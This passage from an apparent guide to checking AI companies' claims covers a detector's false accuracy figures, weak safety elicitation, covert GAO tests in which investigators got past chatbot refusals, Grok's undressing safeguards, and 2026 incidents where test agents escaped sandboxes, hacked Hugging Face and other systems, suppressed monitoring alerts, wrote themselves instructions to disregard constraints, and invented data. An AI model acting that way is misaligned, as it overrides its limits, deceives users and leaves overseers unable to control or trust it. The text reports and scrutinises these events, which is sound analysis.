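Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it let any developer submit as many versions as it had capacity to test. It promised to state this explicitly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until the model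 had received 2,000 fresh votes.

### Workado's AI detector

The gaps so far range from a point or two on GPQA Diamond to a fall of 30 places on LMArena. A small company selling a product built on someone else's model can be much further off, because it may never have run a test.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its customers were mostly marketers and other writers. Workado advertised "98.3% accuracy" and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries, essays and more. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, alleges that Workado had neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They had trained it on research paper abstracts, half written by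 people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. The students had also published results for other kinds of writing. On those, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model classified only 53.2% of AI-written texts as AI-written. Workado had not tested the model on the kind of text its customers submitted.

Accounts of the case often confuse the model's 74.5% accuracy with the 53.2% of AI-written texts it caught. The FTC's press release calls 53% the "accuracy rate" on general text and quotes an official who compared the product to a coin toss. But accuracy also counts the human texts the model got right. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 96% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would have wrongly flagged about half of them. The model did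 miss almost half of the AI texts, so a marketer who used it to check whether a draft would pass as human would often have been falsely reassured.

The narrow training set probably explains this pattern. A detector of this type learns only the differences between the human and AI examples it was trained on, such as how ChatGPT opens an abstract or how rarely it mentions an awkward result. Those clues also work well on new abstracts. A blog post about running shoes has no methods or results, so it lacks most of the clues, and the detector tends to label it human regardless of who wrote it. Text from Claude or GPT-4, which Workado also claimed to detect, could differ from ChatGPT's abstracts in further ways.

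Workado's accuracy figure was true only of a different test set-up, which used academic text. Workado did not mention this, so the figure was misleading by omission. Its claim about training on blog posts and Wikipedia was false when made, if the complaint is right. Workado settled, so no court has tested the allegations, but any customer could have found the students' results on a public website. The final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence and lasts for 20 years, according to Goodman and Metrey (2025), in *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*. The settlement had no monetary component.

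A company that avoids numbers is harder to catch this way. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that DoNotPay advertised its "AI Lawyer" as "the world's first robot lawyer", and that the FTC alleged the product did not live up to its claims.

Workado's customers had a precise accuracy figure that they could have checked in an afternoon. A marketer could have collected 25 old blog posts by colleagues, asked a chatbot for 25 more on the same subjects, and run all 50 through the detector. A detector with 98% accuracy would make one mistake on average, and five or more in only about one of every 300 such tests, while one with 74.5% accuracy would average about 13.

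## Checking statements that a model is safe

A company that calls its model safe may mean that the model *cannot* do something dangerous, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon, because it lacks the knowledge or skill. Or the company may mean that the model could do it but will *refuse*. Suppose Tarn worries that people will use its letter-writing assistant to forge sick notes. "The assistant cannot write a sick note that would fool an employer" is a statement about ability, and "the assistant refuses to write sick notes for people who aren't patients" is a statement about behaviour.

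These two statements need nearly opposite tests. Someone testing ability should give the model every help and, if possible, switch off the safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model knows. Someone testing refusal should leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. How often a model refuses chemistry questions doesn't show how well it could answer them.

### Why weak testing makes a model look safe

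Testers can put more or less effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, for example with tools or repeated attempts. More effort raises the scores a company can report in a launch post, which is probably one reason developers' benchmark scores were about 5 points higher than independent testers' in SPAR's comparison. But a company benefits from less effort in a safety report, because a low score on a hacking test lets it release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards.

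A safety test can understate what a model can do even if nobody cheats. If a model scores 20% on a coding benchmark that the company wants to advertise, its engineers will suspect a fault and look for it. They may find that the model stopped too early or put its answers in the wrong format. The same score on a hacking test is good news for the company, so the same fault is more likely to go unnoticed.

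Several examples come from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models' abilities were not too dangerous.

One example concerns RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks made by the testing organisation METR. On part of it, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the next version, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Changing the tester therefore changed the score ten times as much as changing the model. Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes they weren't comparable because Anthropic was worse at eliciting the model's abilities. He says there may have been a good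 reason, but thinks Anthropic should have explained it.

Google DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability, and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

In the most extreme case, Meta concluded from low scores on hacking tests that its model had no dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't believe the model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was probably right, but its tests were not good evidence for it.

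All these scores come from models that were surpassed long ago, so they don't show what current models can do. Stein-Perlman also calls his examples "cherry-picked", because companies hide most of their elicitation and a systematic comparison is impossible. The examples show that the error can be very large, but not how common it is.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

By the same arithmetic as in Tarn's medical exam, a model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent try has this chance of succeeding at least once in five:

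1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

If each try independently has a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 73%, close to DeepMind's recalculated score. The match is partly luck, since a score of 0.15 doesn't necessarily mean a 15% chance of success.

A model's score over five tries depends on whether the tries are independent. A model that always solves the same 15 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 85 scores 15% whether it gets one try or five. A model with an independent 15% chance of solving each task on each try would also average 15% on one try, but would solve about 56% of tasks within five. If a company publishes only the one-try average, readers can't tell which kind of model it has.

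Whether a safety report should count one attempt or several depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can run eight attempts and see which one works, but someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may not know which of eight sets of instructions is correct, and following a wrong one could waste months. The case for counting several attempts is therefore stronger for hacking and AI research than for biology. Anthropic once planned to count a research task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that somebody could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Anthropic later gave the model a single attempt, and Stein-Perlman prefers the original plan.

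### Safety reports without a threshold

Some of the scores in the 2025 reports were high, and the companies still concluded that the models were safe enough. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported for its o3 model, o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test had little room left to measure improvement. OpenAI nevertheless judged that o3 lacked the dangerous ability in question. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI did not explain how the scores led to that judgment or what result would have changed it.

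A statement that a model is safe fails the third step of the checking procedure if the company never names the score at which it would call the model dangerous, because no score could then contradict the statement. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. It had said that one biology test could no longer rule out danger from Sonnet 3.7 because the model did too well on it. For the next generation, Claude 4, it reported only that the models were below the threshold.

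Developers can reasonably reply that a model that beats experts on written biology questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, where the work takes months and goes wrong in ways the questions don't cover. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post similarly commented that current tests didn't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it went, so companies were sensible to set the bar very high. This justifies a high bar, but the company still has to say where the bar is. Developers also have good reason to keep some details of their methods private, since a full account of how to get the best hacking performance out of a model would help hackers.

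Stein-Perlman himself wasn't sure how much any of this mattered. He doubted that test results had much influence on companies' decisions about release or safeguards.

By 2026, system cards dealt with part of the problem. Some results in Anthropic's September card come from the "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so refusals can't have lowered those scores. But a card may still omit the number of attempts, the tools or the computing budget for some tests. Reuel and colleagues found that developers often omit such settings even for ordinary benchmarks, where secrecy has no safety benefit.

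If a company publishes its settings, a reader can compare the ones behind its safety scores with the ones behind its advertised scores. A company that advertises a model's best result at any effort setting, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, should also test that model for dangerous abilities at its highest setting. If a company allows the model eight attempts for its advertised scores but only one in its safety tests, the results aren't comparable, and both choices favour the company.

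Developers can now rely less on the claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities. In 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that its model probably passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. Once a company accepts that its model may have such abilities, its case for releasing the model depends on safeguards.

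### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested the safeguards of the four most-used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. The test, described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. It labelled the chatbots A to D and did not publish which letter stood for which company.

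The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that quotes the report and the companies' letters. They planned to stop each test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

All four platforms produced the information in less than 12 hours. Two produced plans for a vehicle bomb, one for a drone attack on the grid and one for a firearms attack on the grid. (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) mentions two drone attacks, but GAO's table has only one.) Each platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past these safeguards every time.

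GAO then checked whether the plans would work. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO visited suggested locations, researched the materials and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander. It built nothing and could not verify every step. It called a plan viable if somebody could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied. The plans contained mistakes. For example, one platform proposed attacking a convention centre on a day with no scheduled event. GAO adds that the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

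#### What four tests can establish

GAO tested each platform once and succeeded all four times, but so few attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. If such an attempt worked only 47% of the time on every platform, GAO would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding all four times. For any single company, one success in one attempt shows that the attempt could work, but very little about how often it would.

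Readers can't use the results to rank the companies either, because they don't know which platform was which. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop. Its objection was reasonable, because the platforms faced different scenarios and GAO had no repeated runs to average.

In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. By that count, more than 99% of the responses were acceptable. Kevin Walsh of GAO told FedScoop about a similar conversation with one of the companies, whose representatives had sorted more than 300 prompts. About a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and in other cases the model tried to move the user on to safer ground. Walsh thought the company was close to boasting about its safeguards with this breakdown, and pointed out that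 the investigators got what they wanted anyway.

OpenAI's count and GAO's finding can both be correct, for the same reason that repeated attempts raise a test score. Suppose a chatbot handles 99% of dangerous requests properly, and somebody makes 300 of them. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Real requests aren't independent. A persistent user learns from each refusal, which makes the model more likely to fail on a later attempt, while a company that notices the pattern can close the account. Still, a refusal rate per message is weak evidence of whether a person who keeps trying will succeed. Brinsa rightly makes the same objection to safety reviews that count refusals.

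OpenAI's figure is also self-reported. GAO withheld the conversations, for good reason, so outsiders can't regrade the 325 responses or tell whether the three bad ones contained most of a plan or only fragments.

#### Whether GAO contradicted anyone

None of the company statements quoted in accounts of the report promises that a chatbot will always refuse. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it expects determined users to get past any one of them. OpenAI's letter restated its rule that models "should refuse" when the context indicates illicit intent. That rule is an instruction, so a model that breaks it doesn't make it false. The tests therefore didn't contradict a specific public statement, but they did refute the belief, probably held by many users, that a mainstream chatbot won't help an ordinary person plan an attack. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*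 (2025) had already concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

A company whose model fails to refuse a request can still prevent harm through other safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's staff detected and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse, but these cases can't show how many operations it missed. In GAO's case, one company suspended the undercover account after the testing had ended. That was too late to keep the plan from the user, but it might have been early enough to alert somebody before an attack. Two other companies' systems deleted parts of the conversations the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

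All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but nobody can confirm it without repeating the tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI risks in the new Congress, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Florida has gone to court over ChatGPT's safety.

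Companies are sometimes the first to report problems with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in certain tests where they operated a computer (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). This included knowingly helping, in small ways, with work on chemical weapons. The admission goes against the company's interest, so it deserves more trust than a reassuring result from the same tests would.

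### Grok's image editing

X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company, made a specific statement about a safeguard. Around the end of 2025, users were asking its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Masnick and Bode write in *grok*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that Musk at first joined in with a picture of himself and later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

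On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X said the restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers.

Journalists tested this. Within days, the Guardian found that the separate Grok app would still turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos and could post them on X. In a larger test, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and told it that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and in 29 of 43 in late January. Competing chatbots declined the same kind of request. xAI, which makes Grok, sent Reuters a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

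The failure rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the figures don't show that the safeguard was improving.

Whether the tests contradict X's statement depends on the words "the Grok account". This account answers requests publicly on X, and Reuters found that it was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. The failures came from the chatbot and the app. So the statement may have been true of the public account, though Reuters' finding doesn't show that the account had stopped producing such images entirely. The statement was misleading by omission about Grok as a whole. People who had seen their own photographs altered would have concluded that Grok could no longer do it, and they would have thought otherwise if they had known that the same company still offered the same service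 elsewhere.

If X had announced that "Grok refuses to undress real people", the retests would have shown that the statement was false throughout the period they covered. Even the claim that Grok *usually* refused such requests from these reporters would have been false, because its failure rate was 67%.

### Wording that a test can refute

A single verified failure refutes the claim that a model "always refuses". To refute the claim that it "usually refuses", a tester has to measure the refusal rate over many requests and agree with the company about which requests count.

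| Statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot do this" | One verified success, with any tools and any number of tries |
| "The model always refuses" | One verified failure in the product named |
| "The model usually refuses" | Failures in more than half of a fair sample of requests |
| "The model refuses 99% of these requests" | A failure rate clearly above 1% in a large sample |
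| "We designed the model to refuse" | Evidence about how the company built it; no answer from the model is enough |

The last statement is the safest for a company to publish and the least useful to a customer.

GAO's method can test a claim that a model "always" refuses, but not a claim that it "usually" does, because the investigators stopped once they had succeeded. A test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN was better suited to measuring a rate. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the testers posed as 13-year-olds planning violence and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. Eight of the ten gave some help, and Perplexity and Meta AI gave it in nearly every exchange. With roughly 70 responses per chatbot, this is strong evidence that neither of those two products usually refused such users in early 2026,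 but weaker evidence about adults or other kinds of danger.

A large sample can also support a company's safety claim. If a model's true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all of 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time. A company that reports no failures in 300 such tests therefore has decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the tests resemble what hostile users do.

The statement also has to name the product it covers. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study of four chatbots, tested both the consumer applications and the underlying models, since a company can add safeguards at either level. The same model may behave differently in an app, on a social network or inside another company's software. The type of account can also matter. In its letter to GAO, Grok's developer said it had separate moderation policies for paying customers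 in the United States.

Tarn's launch post might say, "Our assistant is safe and will not forge sick notes." A single forged note would disprove the claim about sick notes, but nobody could fairly decide whether it also disproved the claim that the assistant is safe. Tarn could instead write: "In March 2026 we paid two outside testers to try to get the clinic version of our assistant, with its normal safeguards on, to forge sick notes. They held 400 conversations of up to 30 messages each, half in English and half in Spanish. In 12 of them, the assistant wrote a note that a practising doctor considered convincing. We have published the scoring rules, and we will repeat the test after every major update."

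## Checking statements about a developer's own controls and incidents

Statements about a developer's own controls cover who approves a release, how staff isolate a model during testing, what they monitor, and how they respond when something goes wrong. These statements are the hardest of the five kinds to check because almost all the evidence is in the company's internal logs and messages. A clinic could itself run the sick-note test on Tarn's assistant, for example, but it could not attend meetings of the review board that Tarn says must approve each new version.

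The developer may not know the truth either. Tarn's statement "we have found no incidents" is true if there were none, but also if its monitoring missed them all. Suppose Tarn has ten incidents in a year and catches 60% of them, while a rival has eight and catches 90%. Tarn will report about six and the rival about seven, so the rival will look worse despite having fewer incidents and better monitoring.

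A model can also interfere with the monitoring. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published the same month, found several new weaknesses.

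Outsiders can use published documents to check whether a company has changed its promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. Anyone can confirm a change like that by comparing two versions of a safety framework. Checking whether the company kept the promise while it was in force, however, requires internal records.

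### OpenAI's test environment

In 2026 several of OpenAI's incidents became public in unusual detail. The table gives the dates for the main ones.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test build a message board inside OpenAI's network | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, apparently in late May | 5 August, from OpenAI |
| Agents get out of the test environment and reach the internet | By 26 May | OpenAI, in late May | By 26 August, from OpenAI |
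| Agents compromise an internal service and cause an outage | About 4 July | OpenAI, by 6 July | 5 August, from OpenAI |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI linked it to its own tests days later | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Agents fill a German wiki with posts | August at the latest | OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew weeks before outside researchers published | 4 September, from the researchers; 5 September, from OpenAI |
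| Six cases of models hiding mistakes, inventing data and similar conduct | From October 2025 | OpenAI, within the six months before disclosure | 16 September, from OpenAI |

Before the breach, OpenAI had described how it would handle such events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, lists loss of control as a risk category and has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. California says OpenAI also assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it.

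The first warning signs came the same month. On 12 May, an agent in a test environment left a note asking others to upload a database file that it needed but could not reach, according to CyberScoop. It left the note in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages and one of the few tools it could use. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet, partly by sharing what they knew through these notes. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models leaving the sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run.

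In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found that the agents had compromised the service, cleared the message board and patched the flaw by 6 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI believed it had solved the problem.

Three days later, agents in a hacking test escaped their sandbox through a different flaw in the same service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, which left the sandbox as one of the few remaining protections. According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

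According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face dates the first action it recovered to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents reached its production systems, which run the live service, on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It counted 17,613 actions in all.

#### Who detected the breach

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. California similarly alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. But in the table of contents of its technical report, OpenAI describes its initial response as "OpenAI detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated".

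Both accounts could be correct. OpenAI's staff may have noticed strange activity on their own network without realising that the same agents were inside another company. Publishing the alert and Hugging Face's first message, with timestamps, would settle the question. Until then, readers should credit Hugging Face with finding the breach and treat OpenAI's wording as a claim only that it noticed strange activity on its own network.

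#### How the account grew

OpenAI published its first account of the hack by its models on 21 July. A day earlier, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 28 July, Hugging Face released a technical timeline that Willison called "extremely detailed". The next day, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the timeline with OpenAI's much shorter account.

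The public first heard of the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report along with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarized the new material as showing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

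On this evidence, the July account was literally true but misleading by omission. OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped through an unknown flaw, but not that agents had escaped through the same service in May, or that they had broken it days before the breach. Most readers would have thought less of OpenAI's controls if they had known. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the technical details, because other companies also use Artifactory and attackers could have exploited the flaws, but it could still have mentioned the earlier escape.

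The same technical report has a heading stating that OpenAI ran such evaluations "in a secure environment". This is a fair description of the design, but it is wrong about what happened, since the following sections explain how the agents got out. A statement that OpenAI *designed* the environment to isolate its models would have remained true despite the breach, just as "we designed the model to refuse" remains true when the model fails to refuse.

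METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis alongside OpenAI's report. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the breach but not the escape in May or the outage in early July, so their report is better evidence about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

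### The German wiki

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report about DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Constantin (2026) puts the number at about 18,000 in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

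OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own, acknowledged that it had not told the public, and promised a disclosure framework. Constantin also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing, which would mean they knew by August.

Keeping quiet is different from making a false statement. To show that the wiki incident contradicted OpenAI's statements, a checker would need something the company published while it knew about the incident, such as a list of incidents that it described as complete. The technical report of 26 August doesn't qualify, because it concerned Hugging Face, and the wiki incident was separate. The Reuters report gives reason to doubt that OpenAI would tell the public about such events without pressure.

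Outsiders found the Hugging Face and DSEwiki incidents first because the agents left traces on computers that OpenAI did not own. Nobody outside the company could have found the message board in Artifactory that way. Incidents that stayed inside a company's network are therefore probably underrepresented among those publicly known.

No rule required OpenAI to publish the incidents. According to KQED, California's frontier AI law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin notes that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

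### The disclosure framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework lets any employee flag a suspected case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safety and alignment teams then place the case on one of three tracks.

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
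| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with a possible early notice |

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the slow track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can also delay the release of details. An employee who argues unsuccessfully for publishing a case can take it to senior leadership.

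The earlier incidents give some idea of what the deadlines would have changed. Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, and OpenAI announced its responsibility six business days later, on Tuesday 21 July, which would have met even the strictest deadline. But about ten weeks passed between the escape in late May and the August talk that revealed the message board. The deadlines would have allowed 12 business days for a minor investigation.

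However, under OpenAI's framework, the incidents outsiders care about most, those that reach other people's systems, will usually go on the track without a fixed deadline. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadlines on the other two tracks unless it publishes when an employee flagged the case and which track it chose. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can keep some cases secret. The article also quotes OpenAI calling its previous disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", an admission against its interest.

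The first six cases were milder than the July breach. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, used one, and invented the earnings figures it still couldn't find. Constantin notes in *Not solved* (2026) that all six came from unreleased research models or training runs, so customers could not have found them.

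OpenAI described the cases as behaviour observed in the last six months, although the earliest happened in October 2025. Both can be true if staff only noticed the October case in the spring, but the public still didn't learn of it for about eleven months. To judge a developer's openness, a reader needs to know when an incident happened, when staff noticed it and when the developer disclosed it, since a single "incident date" can hide either slow detection or slow disclosure.

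OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

### California's complaint

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Everything in this account of the lawsuit is an allegation unless it comes from OpenAI.

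In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several assurances:

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges instead |
|---|---|
| It put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development | It removed safeguards during training and experiments, and failed to follow its own internal policies |
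| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, weeks before the breach, that agents had escaped |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent real-world damage | It kept testing despite evidence that they could not contain its models |

The left-hand column gives California's summary, so a checker would need OpenAI's own sentences and their dates. The dates matter because the escape OpenAI has described happened in May. A claim that the sandbox had always held might have been true in April but would have been false in June, even if the employee who wrote it had never heard of the escape.

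Bonta also alleges that similar attacks reached other companies' code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes a breach like the last of these. According to the article, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government heard about it only in September.

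OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's Office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". According to Bonta, OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onwards), which bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also relies on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets a public body act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the community at large. California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of profits and of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant responsible, according to Boone and to Smalley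 (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI replied that California seemed to be targeting it for a problem all the major AI developers have found. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, its stronger safeguards and its disclosure framework, and said it would continue to work with the Attorney General's Office. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but not to the charge of deception, because other companies' incidents have no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own controls accurately.

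California gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond formally, so in early December the case is still at its first stage and no court has tested the allegations. The claim that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive is "alleged and unresolved", but OpenAI has admitted many of the underlying events, including the breach and the missed warnings.

#### Nineteen cases and eighty losses of control

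The two numbers probably count different things, so subtracting 19 from 80 doesn't show that OpenAI is hiding about 60 incidents.

Some of the 19 published cases of misbehaviour involve no loss of control in the ordinary sense. A model that invents earnings figures, for example, has deceived its user but has not escaped. The 19 are therefore not simply a subset of the 80, and more than 61 losses of control could be unpublished.

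The unit of counting may also differ. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries from the model that told itself to disregard its constraints, and published them as one case. If it counted the 80 the way it counted those summaries, three published cases could account for nearly all of them. Some of the 80 may also have been brief escapes that a technician stopped within minutes, which the framework would not require OpenAI to publish.

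The public also hasn't seen OpenAI's sentence, only a summary of it by an opponent in court. OpenAI may have defined what its number counted. A list of the 80 events, with dates, one-line descriptions and which ones OpenAI had published, would resolve most of this uncertainty without revealing how any attack worked.

### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own past cybersecurity tests and found the same kind of failure. It made its first disclosure on 30 July, and by 9 September it had reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems.

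The instructions for these tests described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that the models tried to hide what they did.

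Anthropic's own staff discovered these four incidents in late July or later, and they were disclosed by early September. The evidence had been in the company's files since the day of each test, but nobody had recognised it. An Anthropic employee who said in early July that the company's test environments were closed would have been wrong, but could have sincerely believed it.

The competitor's disclosure seems to have done what routine checks had not, which is a reason to publish incidents that a company might think nobody else needs to hear about. It also makes a developer's silence weak evidence that nothing happened. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had challenged an early Mythos model to escape, and it went further than the challenge required. Meta and Google have since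 confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found another incident involving an Anthropic model. During the institute's testing in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had its own logs and described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of its model.

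### Mistakes in training

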